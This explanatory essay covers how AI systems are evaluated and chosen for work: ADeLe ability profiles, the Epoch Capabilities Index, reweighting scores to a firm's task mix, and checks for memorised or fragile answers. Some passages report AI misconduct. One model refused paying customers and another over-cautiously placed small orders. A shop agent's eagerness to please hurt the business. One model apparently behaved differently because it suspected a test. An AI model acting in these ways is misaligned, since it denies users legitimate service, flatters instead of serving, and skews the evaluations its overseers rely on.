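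These three features account for much of what makes benchmarks hard. Zhou and colleagues could predict models' successes and failures fairly well from them alone. Their conclusion that popular benchmarks partly measure things their makers never intended is slightly too strong, because atypicality and volume are strongly correlated with several of the other demands. Items that need more reasoning also tend to be longer and less familiar, so some of the predictive power of atypicality and volume must come from the reasoning those items require.

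### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

Once every item has a rating, anyone can check whether a benchmark tests what it is meant to test. Zhou and colleagues say a benchmark lacks sensitivity if its items cover only a narrow range of the intended ability, and lacks specificity if they also make heavy demands on other abilities. Many of the 20 benchmarks have at least one of these faults. A set of civil service exam questions, which its makers describe as a test of logical reasoning, also requires a good deal of almost every other ability except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. Several tests of reasoning about time have few items outside a narrow band of difficulty.

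The ratings also help clarify a long argument about whether language models can reason, in which either side could cite results from the same model. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions behind the work, reports that the same model can score above 90% on an undemanding test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a demanding one. For example, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1 scored close to 100% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, it scored 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half.

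According to Zhou and colleagues, the hard half has more items at level 4 for reasoning, which is close to this model's ability, where a small rise in demand lowers the success rate most. This probably explains only part of the drop. On a curve with *a* = 1, a fall from 61.8% to 13.3% would need a rise of about 2.4 levels, but the typical rating rose by less than one. Either this model's curve is unusually steep, or the hard problems are harder in ways that whole-number ratings don't capture.

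The RIMO benchmark is a clearer case. It has one set of olympiad problems with numerical answers and another that requires proofs. Models did worse on the proofs, which the RIMO paper attributes to weak mathematical reasoning. But the two sets have similar ratings for the reasoning they demand, while the proofs are rated much higher for verbal expression. The two sets were also graded differently, which may have added to the gap.

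Among the fifteen models profiled, the larger ones have more knowledge, while reasoning models are better at logic and quantities, as one would expect from training on mathematics and code. Reasoning models are also better at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds, so the benefits of this training seem to extend beyond subjects where a program can easily check the answers. However, only about 300 items test the modelling of other minds, so the evidence for that ability is thin. In both model families where Zhou and colleagues compared sizes, the largest model was only slightly better than the second largest.

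### Predicting success on familiar and new tasks

The strongest argument for the ratings is that they predict results. An *assessor* is a separate model that predicts whether a system will succeed on an item. Zhou and colleagues trained one for each of the fifteen models, using only each item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability. Each assessor was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

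They compared the ratings-based predictor with two others that used the item's text instead. These were a random forest that received a numerical summary of the words and a small Llama model that they had fine-tuned to predict the outcome from the question.

Counting correct predictions would be a misleading test of an assessor. OpenAI's o1 got 84% of the items right, so an assessor that always predicted success would be correct 84% of the time without being able to tell which items o1 would get wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore use AUROC, the probability that the assessor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to a randomly chosen item it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They also measure calibration error, the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates.

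| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 (1 point) | 0.81 (2 points) | 0.75 (4 points) |
| Summary of the words | 0.81 (3 points) | 0.74 (5 points) | 0.48 (11 points) |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 (4 points) | 0.79 (8 points) | 0.69 (12 points) |

The table gives AUROC, with calibration error in percentage points in brackets, averaged over the fifteen models with more weight on the more accurate ones. For "new benchmarks", the assessor had seen no items from the benchmark being tested. On familiar tasks, the ratings are no better than the fine-tuned model at telling successes from failures. They do better on new tasks, where a buyer most needs a prediction. Once GPT-4o had rated the items, training an assessor took about four seconds on a laptop chip, while fine-tuning Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

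Predictions were less accurate for the best models than the averages suggest. On new benchmarks, AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1. An assessor with an AUROC of 0.71 could help a manager decide which of the system's answers to check first, but leaving the others unchecked would be rash. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of items hard enough for strong models to fail, and expect a more varied set to help.

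Microsoft says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure seems to be the AUROC on familiar tasks (0.88 and 0.87), which is not the share of predictions that were correct and does not apply to new tasks.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a much simpler assessor, using only GPT-4o's rating of each item's difficulty from 1 to 5. It did surprisingly well, with an AUROC of 0.73 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on new ones, whether or not the whole benchmark was new. On an unfamiliar benchmark, the assessor based on the 18 rubrics scored only about 0.05 higher. Unlike a general difficulty rating, however, the rubrics also provide a reason for each prediction.

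Using fewer dimensions also weakens the predictions less than one might expect. An assessor that used only six of the nineteen dimensions had an AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks. The most important of the six was how much a task requires knowing what one does and doesn't know. But the best six differ between families of models, so a buyer could not safely rely on one fixed short list.

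### Objections to the method

GPT-4o rates the items and is also one of the models under test. If it rated an item as hard whenever it would have got the item wrong, its ratings would predict its own failures without measuring anything general. But the ratings also predict the results of models from Meta and DeepSeek. When DeepSeek-V3 rated the items instead, the assessors were almost as good, and GPT-4o was still the most predictable of the fifteen models. There was also no consistent link between the items GPT-4o failed and those where its ratings differed from the human consensus.

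These replies address the objection that GPT-4o is predicting itself, but they don't show that its ratings are accurate at the top of the scale. The human raters co-wrote the paper, and they admit to gaps in their knowledge when rating the hardest questions. Different language models may also make the same errors in judging what makes an item difficult.

The choice of items raises a related problem. Zhou and colleagues began with 21,996 items and discarded 27% of them, mainly because GPT-4o judged the official answer wrong or the question unclear, or because two models disagreed on how to mark the answers. A person reviewed 50 items whose official answers GPT-4o had rejected, and in 62% of cases could not tell whether the official answer or GPT-4o was right. The filter probably removed many faulty questions, but it may also have removed some valid ones that were too hard for GPT-4o.

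Another objection is that the dimensions overlap. The learning and abstraction dimension correlates above 0.8 with two others. Zhou and colleagues reply that the abilities can still be distinct, because an item can be written to need a lot of one ability and little of another, even if such items are rare in existing benchmarks. This is a fair defence of the rubrics but a weaker defence of the profiles. An item at level 4 for abstraction, critical thinking and logical reasoning counts towards all three curves, since none of its demands is higher than the others. Similar ability levels on the three dimensions may therefore come largely from the same items. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that the results depend on these correlations and that purer items would help.

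The missing abilities matter more to a shopkeeper. All the items are text questions with definite answers, so they barely test long pieces of work, dealing with people or using tools. The method also has no scale for memory, because Zhou and colleagues consider the psychologists' concept of working memory unhelpful for AI systems. They may be right about answering exam questions, but a profile of the Stockholm café's manager would not have shown that it might forget its earlier orders for gloves. Microsoft says researchers could extend the method to systems that handle images or control robots. The kitchenware managers could write their own rubric for memory.

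The fifteen models are also old. The most accurate of them is the December 2024 version of o1, which Zhou and colleagues ran at its lowest reasoning effort. A late-2026 model would probably solve most of ADeLe's mathematics, and its level would then depend heavily on the imaginary point at level 20. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would split the items now at 5+ into levels 5 to 10+ and leave the lower levels unchanged. Old profiles would stay comparable with new ones, but someone would still have to find items that the new models fail.

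Profiling a current model is fairly simple, apart from this ceiling. The project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, invites others to submit results, rate new benchmarks and add dimensions. A reduced set of 6,179 items gives nearly the same profiles at just over a third of the cost. Other researchers have used the approach to rate tasks from people's jobs.

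### From abilities to propensities

Some failures have little to do with ability. Claude Fable 5.2's small orders and GPT-6.2 Astra's refusal of paying customers both looked more like too much caution than too little ability. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extend the method to such tendencies, which they call propensities. In the usual model of a test, more ability is never a disadvantage, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity.

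One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A very cautious system would take the first, and a reckless one might take the third. Each item therefore has an ideal band, running from *b*₁ to *b*₂, instead of a single difficulty. The probability of success is

*P* = *A* · σ(*a*(θ − *b*₁)) · σ(*a*(*b*₂ − θ)),

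where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) and θ is the strength of the propensity. The first σ penalizes having too little of it and the second having too much. *A* makes the probability equal to 1 in the middle of the band, and the curve becomes steeper when the band is narrow. If the upper limit is infinite, the penalty for excess disappears and the formula becomes the ordinary one for abilities.

In the example, the band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With the paper's scaling and a basic steepness of 1, a system at −1 would always choose well, one at 1 would about 54% of the time, and one at 3 would about 4% of the time.

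A language model (here GPT-4.1) again does the rating, but it estimates the two ends of the band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote rubrics for risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. They made the questions easy so that a wrong answer would reflect a propensity rather than a lack of ability. They then pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other and checked whether the estimates moved the same way.

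The method detected these shifts, and propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks. Combining propensities with abilities gave better predictions than using either alone. However, deliberately pushing a model makes its propensity easier to detect, and answering a short question with three options is very different from ordering stock for a year. The four rubrics also leave out eagerness to please, which damaged Claudius's shop more than any preference for red did. The kitchenware managers would have to write a rubric for it before letting a system bargain with customers.

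## Matching the profile to the work the system will do

An ability profile takes thousands of test items to build, so the kitchenware managers would save a lot of work if they could choose which system to buy from one overall score. The idea is reasonable because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even in different subjects.

### The case for a single score

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 15 benchmarks rank models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79 when they were in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 when they were in different categories. Models that rank high in one category, such as mathematics, therefore also tend to rank high in others, such as coding.

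A single factor accounts for 79.4% of the variation in models' scores in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, and almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives a lower estimate of about half.

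The share that the common factor explains depends on which benchmarks are included. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, for 19 models on five established benchmarks. One of the five is HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. HumanEval scores have a correlation of only 0.04 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of hard general knowledge that isn't among the five. Adding MMLU-Pro would probably have weakened the common factor, although the 0.04 figure is rough because some of these correlations rest on as few as five models.

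In tests of people, a general factor typically captures 40–60% of the variation, so AI models seem to vary along fewer dimensions than people do. A model's abilities can still be uneven, because a correlation describes how models compare with one another, not how good any of them is. Suppose five systems score 90, 92, 94, 96 and 98% on writing letters to suppliers, and 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40% on pricing. The correlation is perfect and one factor captures all the variation, yet none of the five should set prices. An overall score would identify the best system but wouldn't show that it is bad at pricing.

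### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index places models on one scale using 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A plain average would be unfair because models have scores on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score.

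Models that have taken several tests link the others together. Suppose system X beats Y on an easy test, and Z beats X on a hard test that Y never took. Z is then probably more capable than Y, although the two have no test in common. The index does this for all the models at once, using the formula

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the S-shaped curve of item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single items.

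A benchmark's slope determines how sharply it separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from benchmark scores alone. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. That is 24 points above GPT-5, compared with the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

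The index also correlates with models' time horizons, which were not used to build it. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes at a stated success rate. Ho and colleagues found that index scores accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), while the median individual benchmark, among those with enough data, accounted for 62%. A buyer who knew nothing else about two systems should therefore expect the one with the higher index score to be better at most tasks.

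### What the index leaves out

Benchmark rankings agree partly because the models differ in age. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A buyer chooses among current models, which are closer together, and their rankings may vary more from one benchmark to another.

The index also errs in a consistent direction for some developers' models. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. When Epoch AI looked for a second factor, it found a borderline one: models that scored high on it were strong at working through computer tasks but weak at vision and mathematics. The highest scorers were all Claude models, so Epoch AI called the factor "Claudiness".

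Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for some subjects. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as would be expected of a model with a general index of 160. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that recent Claude models do better at software engineering than their general indices would suggest, but that the shortfall in mathematics had shrunk to within a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

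Those differences are modest, and they are between subjects that many benchmarks cover. Differences can be larger in work that few benchmarks resemble. Fable 5.2 holds the record on the index, but eleven systems earned more in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, and a shopkeeper who chose by the index alone would have passed them over. Fable 5.2's suspicion that it was taking a test may partly explain its lower ranking.

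How far to trust the index on unfamiliar work depends on why the common factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want all of them.

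In a deep world, a high index is good evidence that a system can price pans for the kitchenware chain, even if nobody has tested it on that task. In a contingent world, the index is good evidence only about tasks developers have worked on, which may not include pricing pans. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent view. It suggests that a better test would be to find an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for and see whether its scores followed the common factor, although outsiders don't know what models saw in training.

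### How the mix of tasks can reverse a ranking

Any overall score also implies a mix of tasks, and no business's work has the same mix. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would in effect double its weight.

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a revised version of the paper that described pockets and holes, models what happens when an organisation's mix of tasks differs from the benchmark's. In the model, losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when the organisation uses the system most for the tasks it handles worst.

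Suppose the kitchenware chain is choosing between two systems, A and B. The benchmark consists of 50% letters, 40% sales analysis and 10% pricing. The chain's own work is 20% letters, 20% sales analysis and 60% pricing. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Letters | Sales analysis | Pricing | Benchmark's mix | Chain's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 90% | 40% | 87.5% | 61% |
| System B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

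On the benchmark, A scores 0.5 × 95 + 0.4 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 87.5%. With the chain's mix of tasks, it scores 0.2 × 95 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.6 × 40 = 61%. The change in mix alone moves A from 7.5 points ahead of the other system to 19 points behind it.

The drop is the sum, over all the kinds of task, of

(*wᵢ* − *bᵢ*)*Lᵢ*,

where *wᵢ* is the task's share of the chain's work, *bᵢ* is its share of the benchmark and *Lᵢ* is the system's error rate on it. For A, pricing adds 0.5 × 60 = 30 points of error, while having fewer letters and analyses removes 1.5 and 2, for a net loss of 26.5. For B, the sum is zero whatever the mix, because its error rate is the same everywhere. An even system is therefore a safer choice for a buyer who doesn't know what the work will be.

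The managers don't need to know their exact mix of work. If the work other than pricing is split equally between letters and analysis, A is better as long as pricing makes up less than about 24% of the total. They could also use A for letters and analysis and B for pricing. This would get 85% of the jobs right, more than either system alone, and would be the better choice if running both doesn't cost too much.

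Reweighting can give the most weight to the tasks with the fewest test items, which makes the overall score less precise. If the benchmark has 200 items, only 20 are about pricing, and A's 40% comes from getting eight of those right. That score has a standard error of about 11 points. Since pricing is 60% of the chain's work, A's reweighted score of 61% has a standard error of nearly 7 points, compared with about 2 for its benchmark score. B is probably still the better choice, but the managers should test both systems on another hundred pricing cases before they sign a contract.

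The shares also don't measure how hard the tasks are within each category. The chain's pricing cases may be harder than the benchmark's, and reweighting the three averages would not correct for that. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the earlier version of Gans's paper, shows how averages can hide this kind of problem. It represents tasks as points on a line. The AI system has the answers at scattered points and estimates the answers between them, so its errors are largest in the middle of long gaps.

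Suppose there are two gaps, one 1 unit long and the other 9. Their average length is 5. But if tasks are spread evenly along the line, 90% of them fall in the long gap, so the average task sits in a gap of length 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2. A benchmark that gave each gap equal weight would make the system look much more reliable than users found it. In general, the average gap that users meet is longer than the plain average by a factor of

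1 + CV²,

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. If the known points are scattered at random, CV is 1 and users meet gaps twice as long as the average, which also doubles the expected error. A better model, one with more known points, has shorter gaps, but the factor of two remains.

This result depends on users' tasks being spread evenly. If most customers ask about things that the training data covered well, a benchmark could make the system look worse than it is. The condition in the revised paper is more useful because it allows for either outcome. It gives the managers a reason to count their own tasks, but not a standard amount to subtract from every benchmark score.

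Gans recommends that providers report performance by category so that organisations can do this reweighting themselves. The same reasoning affects how much checking to pay for, since checking is most useful on tasks that are both common and often done wrong. The chain could find its mix by sorting a month's worth of jobs into categories, preferably drawn from more than one season. It should repeat the count once the system is in use, because staff who can get a price in seconds may ask for many more of them.

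### From abilities to jobs

Reweighting requires a score for each kind of work, and the chain has none for planning a clearance sale. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) try to fill that gap by describing systems and jobs in terms of the same abilities. They estimate how much of each ability a system has, ask employees how much each ability matters for their work, and combine the two into a suitability score.

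For the system profiles, Prunty and colleagues started with 18 abilities and wrote rubrics in the style of ADeLe. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each rated 19,576 benchmark items. The two models' ratings did not agree for attention and prospective memory (remembering to do something later), so the researchers dropped both abilities. They then merged the remaining 16 into eight groups, because items that required one ability in a group usually required the others too. The loss of prospective memory is unfortunate for a shop, where much of the work has to be remembered and done later.

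The six systems were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini, none of them a leading model at the end of 2026. They had very similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses. All six were strong at factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak at planning, reasoning about how actions will affect objects, and keeping track of things out of sight. The two Gemini 3 models were better than the others mainly at planning and combining information, and only slightly better in knowledge and language.

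The contrast between strengths and weaknesses relies heavily on the statistical model. On average, the systems correctly answered 59% of the items that required factual knowledge and 57% of those that required reasoning about objects and actions. These rates are close because most items required both abilities. Yet the estimated ability levels are 5.6 and 1.2, on a scale where one unit corresponds to one level of demand. The model separates the two abilities by comparing items with different combinations of demands. But no item reached level 5 on any of the eight groups, so the estimate of 5.6 is above every level of demand in the test.

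To find out what jobs require, Prunty and colleagues surveyed people in six fields:

- warehouses and logistics
- manufacturing, maintenance and repair
- numerical, data and programming work
- administration and planning
- customer service, marketing and human resources
- hospitality, sales and client care

Of the 539 respondents, 410 passed the quality checks, which included a quiz on what the abilities meant. Each person chose the five activities most important to their job from a list of 18, such as checking, researching or building rapport. For each activity, they designed a "robot helper" by picking its five most essential abilities and dividing 100 points among them.

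The answers were similar across the six fields. Problem solving and decision making ranked at or near the top in all of them. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and knowing how to carry out procedures received the most points for almost every activity. The fields differed more in secondary abilities. For instance, warehouse workers gave extra points to spatial reasoning, while people in hospitality and sales gave extra points to understanding what others think and feel.

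Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest suitability score for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash came second in each. The other four models had similar scores, and their order varied by activity. GPT-4o-mini, for example, ranked first among them for building rapport. When Prunty and colleagues also took into account how important each activity was to workers, the best candidates for AI overall were researching, administration and analysing data. The 35 responses from one company produced a different list, led by communicating and researching, so the kitchenware chain has good reason to survey its own staff.

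One system scored highest on all 18 activities, so an overall score would have been enough to pick the best of these six. The profiles are more useful for deciding which work to give it, although the scores differ little between activities. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores ranged only from about 4.1 to 4.6. Its abilities varied much more, but averaging over similar sets of abilities inevitably produces similar scores.

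### When a strength can make up for a weakness

A suitability score needs a rule for combining abilities. Prunty and colleagues use a weighted power mean:

*S* = (Σ *wₖ*θ*ₖᵖ*)^(1/*p*)

Here θ*ₖ* is the system's level of ability *k*, *wₖ* is that ability's share of the points, and *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary weighted average. As *p* falls, weak abilities count for more, until only the weakest matters. Prunty and colleagues chose *p* = 0, which gives the geometric mean, as a neutral default.

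An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the chain's staff give 40 points to factual knowledge, 20 to language and 40 to planning. An uneven system has levels of 5.5, 4 and 2 in those areas, and an even one has 3.6 in all three. Like the published levels, these are logarithms, so each is converted to θ = e^level for the calculation, and the result is then converted back.

| Rule | Uneven system | Even system |
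|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Weakest ability only | 2.0 | 3.6 |

The uneven system wins under the default rule and loses under the two stricter ones. The managers therefore need to decide which rule suits the job before they look at the scores.

Averaging makes sense when the system can reach the same result in another way. Prunty and colleagues give the example of someone who makes up for a poor memory for future tasks with structured planning. A system that knows little about enamel pans can still write a decent letter about them if it is good at finding the relevant facts in the catalogue.

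When a job needs several abilities and none can stand in for another, the weakest one limits how well the system can do the job. As Prunty and colleagues point out, a person with excellent spatial reasoning still can't drive a car without having learned the actions involved. In the chain's shops, fluent writing won't make up for a price set below cost. A job whose steps must all succeed can't succeed more often than its least reliable step, and it usually succeeds less often. Four independent steps that each work 85% of the time will all work only 52% of the time (0.85⁴), so judging a system by its weakest step can still be too optimistic.

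In many jobs, a system's other abilities can make up for only some of its weaknesses. For a clearance sale, the system might compensate for weak memory by consulting the sales records, but it must be able to plan. The managers could average the abilities that can replace one another, then apply the weakest-ability rule to the results.

Prunty and colleagues faced the same choice when they estimated the profiles, because they had to assume how abilities combine to determine success on a test item. They chose a "soft minimum", which falls between averaging the abilities and letting the weakest one decide. In simulations with 20 artificial systems whose true abilities they knew, this rule recovered the abilities better than averaging. But they had used the same rule to generate the artificial results, so this shows, as they acknowledge, that the method is consistent with itself. The simulations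 are not evidence that real tasks combine abilities this way.

At the setting they chose, the soft minimum is a harmonic mean, the third rule in the table, applied to the ratio of ability to demand. The suitability scores therefore let strengths make up for weaknesses more easily than the profiles assume. Prunty and colleagues reasonably describe the rule for suitability as the user's decision rather than a fact about the system. Still, a buyer who accepts the profiles has some reason to use *p* = −1 for jobs that resemble the test items.

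The choice made little difference to their own results. When they varied *p*, an average of nearly 12 of the 15 pairwise comparisons between systems stayed the same, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost first place for only one activity, administration, at the most lenient setting. This is to be expected when the profiles have similar shapes and one system is ahead almost everywhere. A choice between systems as different as A and B would depend much more on the rule.

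### Importance and required level

The most serious limitation, which Prunty and colleagues state, is that the points measure how important an ability is, not how much of it the job needs. Suppose the staff divide 100 points identically for two jobs, reordering paper bags and running a clearance sale in nine shops, giving planning 40 points in each. Any system will get the same suitability score for both. If reordering bags needs level 1 planning and the sale needs level 4, a system at level 2 could probably manage the bags but would likely fail at the sale.

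Suitability scores can therefore show that one system is a better match than another, but they are not probabilities of success. Prunty and colleagues recommend using them to choose what to try first. They used importance instead of the demands of individual tasks because employees would take too long to rate those demands across a whole organisation, and most jobs have no existing collection of tasks for a language model to rate.

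The survey also depends on what people notice about their own thinking. Few respondents chose keeping track of unseen objects or monitoring one's own thinking, perhaps because adults do both without noticing. An AI system may lack basic skills like these. A system may also do the work differently from a person, or have tools that reduce the abilities it needs. For example, a stock monitor that reports what is in the back room makes it less important for the system to track things it can't see.

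The kitchenware chain is small enough to measure demand directly. It already has 100 old pricing cases, and a language model could rate them with the same rubrics it used for the benchmark items. The managers could then rule out any system that falls short on an ability that no other can make up for, and use the importance points only to rank the rest. They should leave a margin, because on ADeLe's scales a system whose ability equals the demand succeeds only half the time. On a curve with a steepness of 1, a 90% success rate requires an ability about 2.2 levels above the demand, even if nothing else about the task is difficult.

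## Checking that a score reflects the ability it names

Ruling out a system because its planning is at level 2 makes sense only if the test measured planning. A score can mislead the kitchenware managers because a system can succeed without the ability if it memorised the items, found a shortcut or happened to suit the format. A system with the ability can also fail because of a poor prompt, a missing tool, too little time or an ambiguous task.

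Mitchell describes a neural network that succeeded without the ability its score suggested. It was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, but it relied partly on whether the photograph included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in its training images. At a clinic that photographs every lesion with a ruler, the network would presumably raise many false alarms.

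### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish what a creature does (performance) from what it knows or could do if nothing got in its way (competence). Competence is roughly what AI researchers call ability. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers who compare people with machines usually neglect this distinction.

Psychologists learned from studying infants and animals that removing an obstacle can reveal a hidden ability. Babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they expect things to fall, even though they drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may not have the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one called Nim to sign. He learned some words and short phrases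 but never the grammar.

Firestone suggests three ways to make a comparison fair: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. For example, some image classifiers that had to pick from a fixed list of labels confidently labeled a pattern of visual noise as a crossword puzzle. When experimenters gave people a short list of the same labels, people chose the machine's answer more often than chance would predict.

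Other differences seem to survive fair testing. Firestone's example is a group of image classifiers that could learn whether two shapes touched but not whether they were the same, a judgment people find trivial. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) found that networks might not need feedback connections to reason about images, although researchers had taken such failures as a sign that they do.

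The managers don't need a fair comparison in this sense. If the system prices badly because it can't open the invoices, and it won't be able to open them in the shops either, the failure counts. Hidden competence matters to them only if they could remove the obstacle.

### Looking for memorised answers

Buyers can rarely inspect a model's training data, but they can search the web for the test items and compare the model's results on items published before and after its training ended. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training stopped, and much worse on later ones. If the later problems are no harder, a sharp drop suggests that the model solved the earlier ones without having the ability being tested. Finding no copies of the items online is weaker evidence that the ability is real, because reworded copies are hard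 to trace.

Writing new questions is a better check. In *GSM-Symbolic*, an Apple study, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and wrote 50 new versions of each with different names and numbers. For 21 of the 25 models they tested, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range of scores on the new versions. They suggested contamination as one explanation.

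Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of those models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. For five of the eight, the change was not significant under any of the four other prompt formats they tried. The new versions of the questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which made the arithmetic harder. These findings undermine the claim that models in general did worse on new questions, but they don't show that contamination had no effect. A model that gets 85 of 100 original questions right has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected.

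Fresh items therefore have to be as hard as the old ones. The kitchenware chain's 100 pricing cases come from its own files, so no model is likely to have seen them in training. But if the system can open this year's price list during the test, it can look up what the buyers decided.

### Changing the details of a task

Before altering test items to see whether a model's results change, testers should run the original items twice to measure how much the results vary on their own. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with logic puzzles. GPT-5's two sets of results agreed 97% of the time, and GPT-5-mini's agreed 79% of the time. About a fifth of GPT-5-mini's results would therefore change even if the alteration had no effect.

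The next check is to change details that should not affect the answer. In the best-known example, from Mirzadeh and colleagues, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Irrelevant clauses like the one about size lowered the accuracy of every model tested, by more than 65% in the worst case. For some models, showing them eight worked examples of the same question without the extra clause made little difference.

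Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. A large drop in score after an irrelevant change usually does suggest that a model had succeeded without the ability, since a model that turns every number into an operation will do well until a problem includes a number that doesn't matter. But Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, found signs that a model can also fail despite having the ability. They wrote their own distracting clauses, because Apple had not released its set, and traced the failures of Llama 3.3 70B to the stage where the model plans which operations to use. Amplifying a small set of internal components that work against the wrong plan corrected about half of the failures. In those cases, at least, the model seems to have had what it needed to find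 the right plan.

By 2026, irrelevant facts had mostly stopped lowering the accuracy of strong models that reason before answering, at least in English logic puzzles. In *QMFOL* (2026), adding 20 irrelevant rules lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 98.1% to 96.4% at high reasoning effort, and from 68.1% to 54.7% with reasoning turned off. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reports that accuracy stayed stable with 32 irrelevant rules for most of the open-weight models it tested, although one version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64 rules.

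Models do worse in languages with less training text. *BanglaMATH* (2025) found that adding two irrelevant facts to school mathematics problems in Bangla reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%, though the test had only 60 problems. In *DAGGER* (2026), reasoning models still lost 14 to 20 points on Bangla problems. A retailer whose invoices are in Bangla should not rely on a result from English logic puzzles.

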